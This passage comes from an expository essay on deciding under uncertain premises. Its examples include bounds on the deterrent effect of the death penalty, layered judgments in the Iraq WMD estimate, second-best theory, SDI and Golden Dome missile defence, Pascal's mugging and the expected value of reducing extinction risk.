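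Manski and Pepper therefore begin with almost no assumptions. No state's rate in either year was above 32.8, so they suppose only that the missing averages lie between 0 and 35. If every state had had the death penalty in 1977, the national rate would have been 0.7 × 9.7 plus 0.3 times an unknown number between 0 and 35, which gives 6.8 to 17.3. If no state had had it, the same method gives 2.1 to 26.6. The effect of the death penalty therefore lies between 6.8 − 26.6 and 17.3 − 2.1, or between −19.8 and +15.2. They then add assumptions one at a time:

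| Assumption added | Effect on homicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The missing averages lie between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| The effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| Apart from the death penalty, the national rate would have changed by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to +12.7 |
| It would not have changed at all | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| The missing averages lie between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

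Even the last range includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether the death penalty deters murder. The ranges reflect missing information about what would have happened under a different law, so unlike ordinary margins of error, they would stay just as wide if the police had counted every homicide perfectly.

The assumption about the trend can determine the answer by itself. No state had the death penalty in 1975, when the national homicide rate was 9.6. If the rate would have stayed the same through 1977 without the death penalty, the effect was between 6.8 − 9.6 and 17.3 − 9.6, which gives the −2.8 to +7.7 in the table. If the rate would have changed by some amount b anyway, we must subtract b from both ends. Someone who thinks the rate would have fallen by 3 or more must conclude that the death penalty increases homicide, while someone who thinks it would have risen by 8 or more must conclude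 that the death penalty deters it. They could argue about deterrence without noticing that they disagree about the trend.

The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) also finds the existing studies uninformative about the effect on homicide, and warns that single estimates look certain but sacrifice much of their credibility. Manski sat on the committee, so this finding is less independent than it looks. Economic consultants object that clients can't use a range in practice. A legislator given a range of −19.8 to +15.2 does learn almost nothing about the death penalty, but also learns that anyone offering an exact figure got most of it from assumptions.

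### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

In the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2022), Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, describes forecasts that turned out completely wrong even though experts had derived them validly from plausible premises and almost everyone agreed. Sometimes the false premise was a conclusion from the analysts' own model rather than an observation.

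In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March, and searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that a presidential commission later concluded the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

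The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found several cases of what it called layering, in which analysts based new judgments mainly on earlier ones without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. For example, the agencies had judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it within the past year. They based this largely on a judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. They based that, in turn, largely on the judgment that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

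Invented probabilities show how much doubt can disappear this way:

| Judgment | Probability if the previous judgment is right | Probability with earlier doubts included |
|---|---|---|
| The truck indicates weapons activity | 70% | 70% |
| Iraq was moving chemical weapons | 80% | 56% |
| Iraq was producing and stockpiling them | 80% | 45% |

Each analyst in this chain could honestly write "probably". A reader who sees only the last judgment would take it to be 80% likely, though the chain supports only 45%. Other evidence might raise that figure, but the reader would need to know the chain was weak to ask for any.

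The real evidence about the trucks was even weaker. The presidential commission concluded, in findings that OnTheIssues reprints, that analysts had relied too heavily on the trucks. Analysts also did not realise that they might be seeing more activity at suspect sites because satellites were photographing those sites more often.

Analysts reasoned about biological weapons in much the same way. They judged that Iraq's programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, mainly because they believed Iraq had mobile laboratories. Most reports of these laboratories came from one man, code-named Curve Ball, whom the US agencies could not question directly.

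Once analysts took the weapons for granted, they easily explained away contrary evidence. They assumed that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors found no biological weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. The Senate chapter *Explaining Uncertainties* records that analysts even had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the programmes. If a failure to find weapons is taken to show that they are well hidden, no inspection can count against the belief that they exist.

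American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1973, when they assumed that Egypt would not attack Israel before rebuilding its air force. In an essay by the CIA veteran Jack Davis, reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), a supervisor explains that the analysts had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they waited for Y, then for Z, and by then the war had begun.

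The rush to finish the 2002 estimate made layering more likely. The agencies usually took months to write an estimate of this kind, but they finished this one in under three weeks, partly by copying language from earlier papers. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the Senate committee that those experts would only have agreed with the estimate.

Politicians then removed more of the doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that US officials dropped caveats and probabilities from their public statements. In Britain, an official review concluded that the government's published dossier may have left readers thinking the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was, according to PBS (2004). The Senate committee found no evidence that politicians also pressed analysts to change their judgments, but three of its Democratic members disagreed, as the Arms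 Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports.

It would be unfair to say the analysts should have known Iraq had no weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, had lied about its programmes and had obstructed inspectors. The presidential WMD Commission accepted that analysts of closed regimes must often extrapolate from thin information. The Senate committee thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons and accepted that building on earlier judgments can be legitimate, but it objected to analysts presenting their judgments as facts.

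### Keeping the "if" beside the recommendation

The easiest way to keep an assumption from being treated as a fact is to state it in the same sentence as the advice. Instead of "the government should spend $200 million on the antiviral", the advisers could write "if a drug that stops the virus in a dish will also stop it in patients, the government should spend $200 million on it". Officials who summarise a report tend to cut the section on limitations first, but they would have to rewrite this sentence to remove its condition. The longer version also prompts readers to ask how often such drugs work in patients.

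To guard against layering, analysts can record under each judgment which parts were observed and which were inferred. With such a record, a reader of the Iraq estimate could have traced the 500-ton figure back to the truck. The record should also show when two judgments rest on the same source, so that nobody counts one informant twice.

Advisers can also borrow Manski's method and report what they would conclude from weaker assumptions. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill a million people in a country without the drug. The figures are again invented:

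| Assumption added | Lives the drug would save |
|---|---|
| The drug does no harm | 0 to 1,000,000 |
| It cuts the risk of death by 40–60% in patients who get it in time | 0 to 600,000 |
| Between 30% and 70% of patients get it in time | 120,000 to 420,000 |
| Both figures are exactly 50% | 250,000 |

A minister who sees only the last line of the table might think the advisers know much more than they do. If she sees the whole table, she can tell that the assumption about patients getting the drug in time rules out the possibility that the drug saves no one, and she can ask the people who run hospitals whether 30% is realistic. A wide range can still be useful. If saving 120,000 lives would justify the price, she doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 250,000.

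It also helps if the people who develop an idea are not the ones who recommend acting on it. The economist Colander describes how classical economists kept their science strictly separate from policy advice, partly because they expected colleagues to claim scientific authority for their own preferences. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann wanted scientists and engineers in nanotechnology to distinguish publicly between what the laws of physics allow and what anyone could build. The post also says that people who reason in the if-and-then style often have a strong stake in the outcome, which is a good reason not to leave that judgment to them.

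After the 2002 Iraq estimate, according to the National Intelligence University, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty, and the agencies adopted analytic standards in 2007. Such rules help only if analysts base their confidence on the whole chain of reasoning. The 2002 estimate already had a box listing confidence levels, but nobody had clearly defined them, and analysts who had forgotten they were assuming something could sincerely write "high".

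## Is a plan still worth having if its premises are only partly true?

The truth of a premise such as "the drug would get to enough people" is usually a matter of degree. Hospitals might get the antiviral to 70% of patients in time, or to 30%. Depending on the plan, a shortfall like that could lose part of the benefit, lose all of it, or leave people worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Gradual and threshold plans

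Suppose an island expects an epidemic that would kill 5,000 people. One plan is to stock a drug that saves anyone who gets it in time. The plan's premise is that the drug will reach all 5,000 in time, but if it reaches only 80% of them, it still saves 4,000 people. This is a gradual plan, because its benefit shrinks steadily as the premise weakens.

Another plan is to close the border and test the few people who must still enter. Suppose 20 of them will be infected, any one who gets through will start the whole epidemic, and the closure will cause 500 deaths by delaying medical supplies. This is a threshold plan, because most of the benefit disappears once the tests fall below a certain accuracy. If each infected traveller has a 90% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The closure then prevents 608 deaths on average and causes 500.

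| Patients reached, or infected travellers caught | Drug: lives saved | Closed border: average lives saved, minus the 500 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4,950 | 3,590 |
| 95% | 4,750 | 1,292 |
| 90% | 4,500 | 108 |
| 80% | 4,000 | −442 |
| 50% | 2,500 | −500 |

If the tests catch fewer than about 89% of infected travellers, closing the border causes more deaths than it prevents. A minister who hears that the tests are "80% effective" could easily, and mistakenly, think she is getting most of the benefit.

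Averages can also mislead her about a threshold plan. Suppose the advisers think the tests are equally likely to catch 99% or 81% of infected travellers. If the tests caught the average, 90%, the plan would gain 108 lives. But it gains 3,590 lives at 99% and loses 426 at 81%, so the average gain is about 1,580. For the drug, the average rate is enough, because an equal chance of reaching 99% or 81% of patients saves 4,500 people on average, the same as reaching 90% for certain. Advisers who recommend a threshold plan should therefore report the range of possibilities as well as their best guess.

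### The theory of the second best

Most plans depend on several conditions, and meeting more of them isn't always better. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They considered the conditions that together make an economy efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another. They proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

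In a hypothetical example, a monopoly makes a chemical and can sell Q tonnes at 100 − Q dollars each. Each tonne costs $20 to make and causes $30 of pollution damage to the neighbours. The net benefit to society, which is the chemical's value to buyers minus production costs and pollution damage, is 50Q − Q²/2 dollars. This is highest at 50 tonnes.

The monopoly makes only 40 tonnes, because selling more would lower the price of every tonne. If regulators break it up, competition pushes the price down to $20 and output rises to 80 tonnes. Regulators could also tax the pollution at $30 a tonne, with or without the break-up.

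| Policy | Output in tonnes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the monopoly alone | 40 | $1,200 |
| Break it up | 80 | $800 |
| Tax its pollution | 25 | $938 |
| Break it up and tax pollution | 50 | $1,250 |

It is best to both break up the monopoly and tax the damage, but doing either one alone is worse than doing nothing. The monopoly holds output down to keep its price high, but it also produces more than it would if it counted the damage to its neighbours. These two effects nearly cancel out, so correcting only one moves output further from the best level. If the damage were below $20 a tonne, breaking up the monopoly would help even without the tax.

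Philosophers use this result to criticize the common practice of describing a perfectly just society and then recommending that we make ours more like it. Amartya Sen points out in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer either to a mixture, though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of inferring that whatever is closer to the ideal is better. Perhaps no country would have an army in an ideal world, but a country that disbands its army while its neighbours keep theirs may end up worse off.

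Critics point out that the theorem doesn't show that partial reforms usually do harm. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that reforming one part of an economy is still a good idea if that part doesn't interact with the fault elsewhere. For example, a monopoly in chemicals is no reason to tolerate one in haircuts. Yew-Kwang Ng added in 1977 that finding the true second-best policy takes information that governments rarely have. He thought that governments should generally follow the usual rules if they can't tell in which direction to depart from them. David Wiens defended a wider use of the theorem in 2020, arguing that the same mathematics can apply to principles of justice.

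The critics' point about interaction seems right for policy. Anyone who cites the theory against a reform should say which fault the reform would expose, as one can for the chemical monopoly. Otherwise people could use the theory to oppose almost any improvement.

### The premises of the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Until then, the United States had relied mainly on deterrence, the threat to retaliate after a Soviet attack. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight, partly with weapons in space. Nobody seriously doubted that the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so the threat premises were fairly secure. The plan premises were much more speculative:

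- Engineers could build weapons able to stop nearly all the missiles and warheads in a mass attack.
- The satellites and radars would survive an attack on the defence itself.
- The United States could extend the defence for less than it would cost the Soviet Union to defeat it.
- The software controlling the defence would work the first time anybody needed it.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, turned the first three into tests in a speech in February 1985. Under the Nitze criteria, a defence should be effective, survivable and cheaper to extend than to defeat. The last test matters because the attacker can respond by adding warheads. If stopping one more warhead costs $10 million and adding one costs $2 million, the attacker can undo every improvement at a fifth of the price.

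The criteria also interact, so meeting only some of them can be worse than meeting none. Suppose a defence works well but its satellites are easy to destroy. In a crisis, the other side would have a strong reason to shoot at them first. A useless defence would give it no such reason, so improving the weapons without protecting the satellites could make war more likely.

In 1987, an American Physical Society study group with access to secret research examined one part of the first premise, directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). It found that every candidate needed to improve at least 100-fold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

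This finding meant that a government deciding in 1987 couldn't reasonably treat the laser premise as established. It didn't show that the weapons were impossible, and it didn't cover interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, which the programme was already turning to.

The computer scientist David Parnas attacked the software premise in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a series of short essays explaining why he had resigned in 1985 from a panel advising SDI on computing. Programmers normally make large programs reliable by letting people use them and correcting the errors that turn up, but nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to find the errors in SDI's software. The software would also rest on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could secretly change. And since the battle might last less than an hour, programmers couldn't repair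 anything during it.

Other members of the panel answered that a decentralised design, in which each part of the defence could fight largely on its own, would make the software manageable. Such a design would stop some errors from spreading, but it would not address Parnas's main concern, the lack of a realistic test.

The Strategic Defense Initiative never produced the shield Reagan described. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion*, written by critics of missile defence, concludes that even a scaled-down version couldn't meet its technical requirements. An attacker could overwhelm the interceptors with cheaper warheads or fool them with decoys. But the Soviet Union collapsed while the work was under way, which removed much of the original threat, so the history is not a clean test of the plan's premises.

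### What is a 90% shield worth?

Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and a shield stops 90% of them. The remaining 100 could destroy 100 cities. Stopping 90% of burglars would be very good, but a missile shield with that success rate would leave the country in ruins, so it couldn't achieve Reagan's announced aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. For that aim, missile defence is a threshold plan with a threshold close to 100%.

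Supporters replied that an imperfect shield still complicates an attack. A military planner who wants to destroy American missile silos before they can fire must hit particular targets, and can't know which warheads will get through. The table shows how many warheads the planner must send for a 90% chance of destroying one target, assuming every warhead works and the shield stops each one independently.

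| Share stopped | Warheads that get through, out of 1,000 | Warheads needed per target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 22 |
| 99% | 10 | 230 |

1,000 warheads are enough for 1,000 silos if there is no shield, but for only about 45 if a shield stops 90% of warheads. Missile defence is a gradual plan for protecting silos, and even the 50% shield is useful.

The reply is good, but it defends a different policy. It assumes that the attacker needs to hit particular targets, but any 100 warheads that get through are enough for an attacker who only wants to kill a great many people. It also assumes that the attacker won't build more warheads, which is why Nitze's cost test matters so much. A shield that protects silos better than cities leaves the country relying on deterrence, which Reagan had hoped to replace. A government can reasonably pay for such a shield,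 though probably not as much as it would pay to be safe from nuclear weapons.

Parnas also disputed a popular argument among supporters that three layers of defence, each stopping 90% of whatever reached it, would cut 1,000 warheads to 100, then 10, then 1. He objected that nobody had evidence for the 90% figure, and that the layers would not be independent. For example, if all three layers share software that has a 5% chance of failing and letting everything through, the expected number of warheads that get through rises from 1 to about 51.

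### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the order covered every kind of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) reports that Trump has said the shield will block "very close to 100%" of threats. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in 1983, was meant to stop ballistic missiles. Officials now also worry about cruise missiles, drones and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, but their plan rests on most of the same premises as SDI.

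Officials disagree most openly about the cost. The Pentagon expects to spend about $185 billion on Golden Dome over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) quotes General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, calling the trillion-dollar figure a "myth" because it isn't an estimate of what the Pentagon is building.

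According to MeriTalk's *Sen King*, David Mosher, the budget office's head of national security analysis, told senators in September that the office had priced a notional system that would do what the order asked, not the Pentagon's system. The two figures can therefore both be right. If they are, as the office suggested, either the Pentagon is building something more limited than the order called for, or other budgets will pay for part of it.

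Most of the $1.2 trillion would go to interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the budget office's reasoning. The interceptors would have to hit a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, so they must already be close to the launch site. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are over the wrong place at any moment. To keep 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit. They would cost $22 million each on average and last about five years.

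These figures allow a rough check of Nitze's last criterion. If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles, each extra missile an enemy can launch at the same time requires 780 more satellites. At $22 million each, they would cost about $17 billion, and the United States would have to replace them every five years. A missile costs a tiny fraction of that. Cheaper launches would barely help, because they account for less than 5% of the cost of this layer. On the budget office's assumptions, space interceptors fail the criterion by a wide margin, although ground-based interceptors might do better.

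Guetlein told Congress in April that the Pentagon won't produce the interceptors if they are not "affordable and scalable", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). This condition is sensible but weaker than Nitze's, because the United States might be able to afford a defence that an enemy could still defeat for much less.

Development continues. Twelve companies passed ground tests in August, and flight tests will start in 2027. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), found that the agency building new missile-tracking satellites was overestimating how ready some critical technology was. At least one part of the wider effort may therefore run late.

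Survivability looks more doubtful than it did when Trump signed the order. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile in October. Reuters couldn't establish whether it hit. American officials also regard the technology as a threat to their own satellites, since a weapon that can chase a missile may be able to chase a spacecraft. Destroying thousands of interceptors would be hard, but an attacker would only need to disable some of the 20 or so within reach of its launch sites to open a gap for long enough to fire through.

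Parnas's objection still applies, but with less force. The first large Golden Dome tests focused on software and on linking sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). American crews have also used regional missile defences in war. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, testified that engineers sent out hundreds of updates in two years in response to what they had seen (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Crews sometimes changed tactics within a day of an enemy doing so.

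This is the correction through real use that Parnas thought SDI would lack. It is good evidence about repeated attacks with conventional missiles, but much weaker evidence about a single nuclear attack, after which there may be no chance to send out an update. Collins also described large and complex salvos as "a very tough problem".

Golden Dome also depends partly on directed energy. Guetlein expects a first stage, built mainly from existing weapons, to be complete by 2028, and a second, which would use directed energy and other new technology, by 2035. The physicists' 1987 findings are too old to settle what lasers will be able to do by then, but the plan again relies on directed-energy weapons before anyone has shown that they can do the job.

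The budget office concluded that even the $1.2 trillion system it assessed "would not be an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It also warned that smaller adversaries might respond by building more long-range missiles or better countermeasures. Today's defence is far more limited. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes that it has 44 long-range interceptors, which even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm.

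Supporters give the same reply as in the 1980s. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's head of space policy, told the Senate that several layers of defence "will complicate adversary attack planning" and strengthen deterrence alongside the threat of retaliation. This argument doesn't require the defence to stop close to 100% of an attack, but it does require that rivals not respond by adding missiles. The budget office thought Russia and China might do so, even though they could already overwhelm its notional system.

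In September Guetlein announced a narrower priority, defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. This makes the threshold much easier to reach. Two independent layers that each stop 90% of warheads would have about a 90% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of ten, but would let through an average of ten in an attack of 1,000. TWZ points out that much cheaper interceptors on land or at sea could also handle small attacks, though not in the boost phase. A programme with this aim therefore depends less on the premise about space interceptors, which is the most expensive one to make true.

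It is unclear whether the narrower priority replaces the original aim or is only a first step towards it. In April Guetlein told the Senate that the system was designed to protect the entire homeland. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by late September Senator Angus King had concluded from the cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards", and asked who would be protected and who wouldn't. The Golden Dome office declined to comment. Without an answer, Congress can't tell how much of the system could fail before it stopped being worth the money.

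## Can high stakes justify acting on improbable premises?

Someone who concedes that a plan will probably achieve nothing can still argue for it, because the loss it might prevent is so large. This argument is often good, but it has limits, some of which are easy to calculate.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the plan averts the loss, L the size of the loss, and C the cost of the plan. If nothing else matters, the plan is worth its cost when:

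p × L > C

Suppose the full cost of the antiviral, covering development, factories and stockpiles, is $20 billion, and the advisers still put the probability that all five premises are true at 0.063. The programme is worth its cost if the drug would prevent more than about $317 billion of damage, which is $20 billion divided by 0.063. If the government values each life at $5 million, that is about 63,000 lives. A pandemic that killed a million people would far exceed this threshold, so the programme would be worth its cost despite a 94% chance of not averting one.

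Only successes that would not have happened without the plan should count toward p. If private developers would have delivered the drug anyway in a third of the successful cases, p falls to 0.042 and the threshold rises to about $476 billion. Passing the threshold shows that the programme is better than doing nothing, but not that it is the best use of the money.

### When the remedy can cause the disaster

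To test the drug, scientists might have to make dangerous viruses, and one could escape. Let h be the probability that the programme itself causes a catastrophe of the same size, which the drug then fails to stop. The programme's net value is:

L × (0.063 − h) − C

| Chance h that the programme causes the catastrophe | Net value if the loss is $1 trillion | Net value if the loss is $100 trillion |
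|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$43 billion | +$6,280 billion |
| 0.03 | +$13 billion | +$3,280 billion |
| 0.05 | −$7 billion | +$1,280 billion |
| 0.063 | −$20 billion | −$20 billion |
| 0.07 | −$27 billion | −$720 billion |

Higher stakes strengthen the case for the programme only while h is below 0.063. When h is 0.063, the size of the loss makes no difference and the government wastes $20 billion. Above 0.063, higher stakes make the programme worse. An advocate who relies on the size of the loss must therefore estimate h as carefully as p.

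A drug programme with a 6% chance of causing a pandemic would be extraordinarily reckless, so h is unlikely to be large enough to outweigh the antiviral's expected benefit. The comparison is much closer for plans with a tiny chance of success. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world is enough to cancel the benefit of a one-in-a-million chance of saving it, and hardly anyone can estimate risks that small.

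### Deflecting asteroids

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) weighed the harm an asteroid impact could do against its low probability. An asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill over a billion people. Such impacts happen once every few hundred thousand years, so the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. Sagan and Ostro thought it reasonable to spend $300 million on a telescope survey to find nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. They opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids before anyone found one on a collision course.

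They reasoned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They thought deliberate or accidental misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact. If they were right, h is greater than p, and early development makes people less safe however terrible an impact would be. Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* retells the story Sagan used to illustrate such dangers, in which the ancient city of Camarina drained its marsh to improve public health and then fell to enemies the marsh had kept out.

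Sagan and Ostro thought waiting would do little harm, because the survey would usually give decades of warning. But comets from the outer solar system may arrive with only a few months' notice. All comets together might make up a quarter of the serious hazard, though Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those from the outer solar system was probably unaffordable anyway.

Their own recommendation also raises h somewhat. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for an attacker to use. If a survey found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might need to wait only a few years for one.

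The weak point in their argument is that they never estimated the chance of misuse and relied mainly on the examples of Hitler and Stalin. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes that such weapons are a serious worry. A ruler with nuclear missiles can destroy cities within an hour, while an asteroid could take years to arrive, and other countries might see it coming. That makes misuse unlikely, but its probability would have to be below 1 in 5,000 per century for early development to be safer. Governments have not waited to develop the technology. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, and Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* later returned to the dilemma.

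### Pascal's mugging

The rule p × L > C has the strange consequence that, however small p is, a large enough loss justifies acting. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

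The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the number, though it takes only a few symbols to write, is so large that ordinary doubt about the stranger's claim can't offset it. Multiplying it by the tiny probability that the claim is true still gives an enormous expected loss, so the rule implies that you should pay. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he had no satisfactory explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning.

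Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The problem doesn't require an infinite reward, though. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

One reply is that the stranger might just as easily kill people because you paid. This works only if the two possibilities cancel almost exactly, since any remaining difference is huge once multiplied by such a large number. Another reply is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025) lists several proposed thresholds: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 in 10 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

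The higher thresholds seem too high. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. The result of applying a threshold also depends on how people divide a project. If 1,000 donors each raise its chance of success by one in 10 million, each donor following Borel's rule would ignore their own contribution, though together they raise the chance by one in 10,000.

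Arguments from high stakes don't always rely on tiny probabilities, though critics sometimes dismiss them all as muggings. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander answered Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had criticised charities working on AI risk. Matthews objected that nobody can tell one absurdly small reduction in the risk of doom from another that is many times smaller. Alexander agreed that arguments based on such tiny numbers are philosophically shaky, but said that people worried about AI rarely use them and usually give estimates in whole percentages. The antiviral's 6.3% is also far too high to raise this problem.

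### Why a bigger claim may deserve less weight

Karnofsky answers the mugger in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) by arguing that a rough estimate should change our minds less than a careful one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, for example, treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

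Karnofsky applies the same idea to plans. Suppose the values of possible plans follow a bell curve centred on zero, and measure value in units of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Someone estimates that a plan is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of s. Weighting the estimate and the starting assumption by their precision gives:

Adjusted value = X / (s² + 1)

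If the estimate is 10 and the error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error is as large as the estimate, the formula becomes X / (X² + 1), which gives about 0.1. The table compares this with a simpler adjustment that assumes a 99.99% chance that the plan is worthless.

| Claimed value | Assuming a 99.99% chance it is worthless | Karnofsky's adjustment, with error as large as the claim |
|---|---|---|
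| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A mugger can overcome any fixed discount by naming a bigger number, but under Karnofsky's adjustment a bigger number makes the threat count for less. Advocates can therefore gain more from better evidence than from bigger claims. If a claim of 10 has an error of 10, halving the error nearly quadruples the adjusted value, while doubling the claim with the same error only doubles it.

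*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a separate reason to distrust the highest of many estimates. The option that looks best usually turns out worse than expected, even if each estimate is right on average. For instance, if a government compares 100 worthless programmes and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky had shown how to calculate expected value properly but had not given a reason to stop maximising it. Ord also thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. On a bell curve, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value near zero. That practically rules out exceptional plans before anyone has examined them.

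A different starting assumption can reverse the result. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is worth 10,000 and the rest are worth nothing, and that a rough study approves half of the good plans and 1% of the others. An approved plan then has about a 5% chance of being good, so its expected value is nearly 500. The eradication of smallpox suggests that a few plans are exceptionally good. Karnofsky's argument is therefore convincing against claims with almost no evidence, but it does not justify ignoring every rough estimate of a large benefit.

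### How much is it worth to prevent extinction?

People who want to prevent human extinction often count everyone who might ever live, which makes the potential loss enormous. Bostrom, for example, supposed that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives.

Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that surviving one danger doesn't secure the next billion years, because humanity would also have to survive every later century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century near 20%.

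Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates what safety in one century is worth if the risk never falls. Suppose every century has the same value and the same risk r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries, including this one.

- At a risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth 5 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 of a century.
- At a risk of 2%, surviving is worth 50 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 1.8%, gains 0.002 × 50, which is also 0.1.

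Removing a tenth of a risk isn't more valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is ten times as valuable when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding it.

Thorstad also recalculates the benefits of a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who made the original estimates, assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years.

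| Risk of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life saved | If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century | If the programme also helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2% | $5 or less | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

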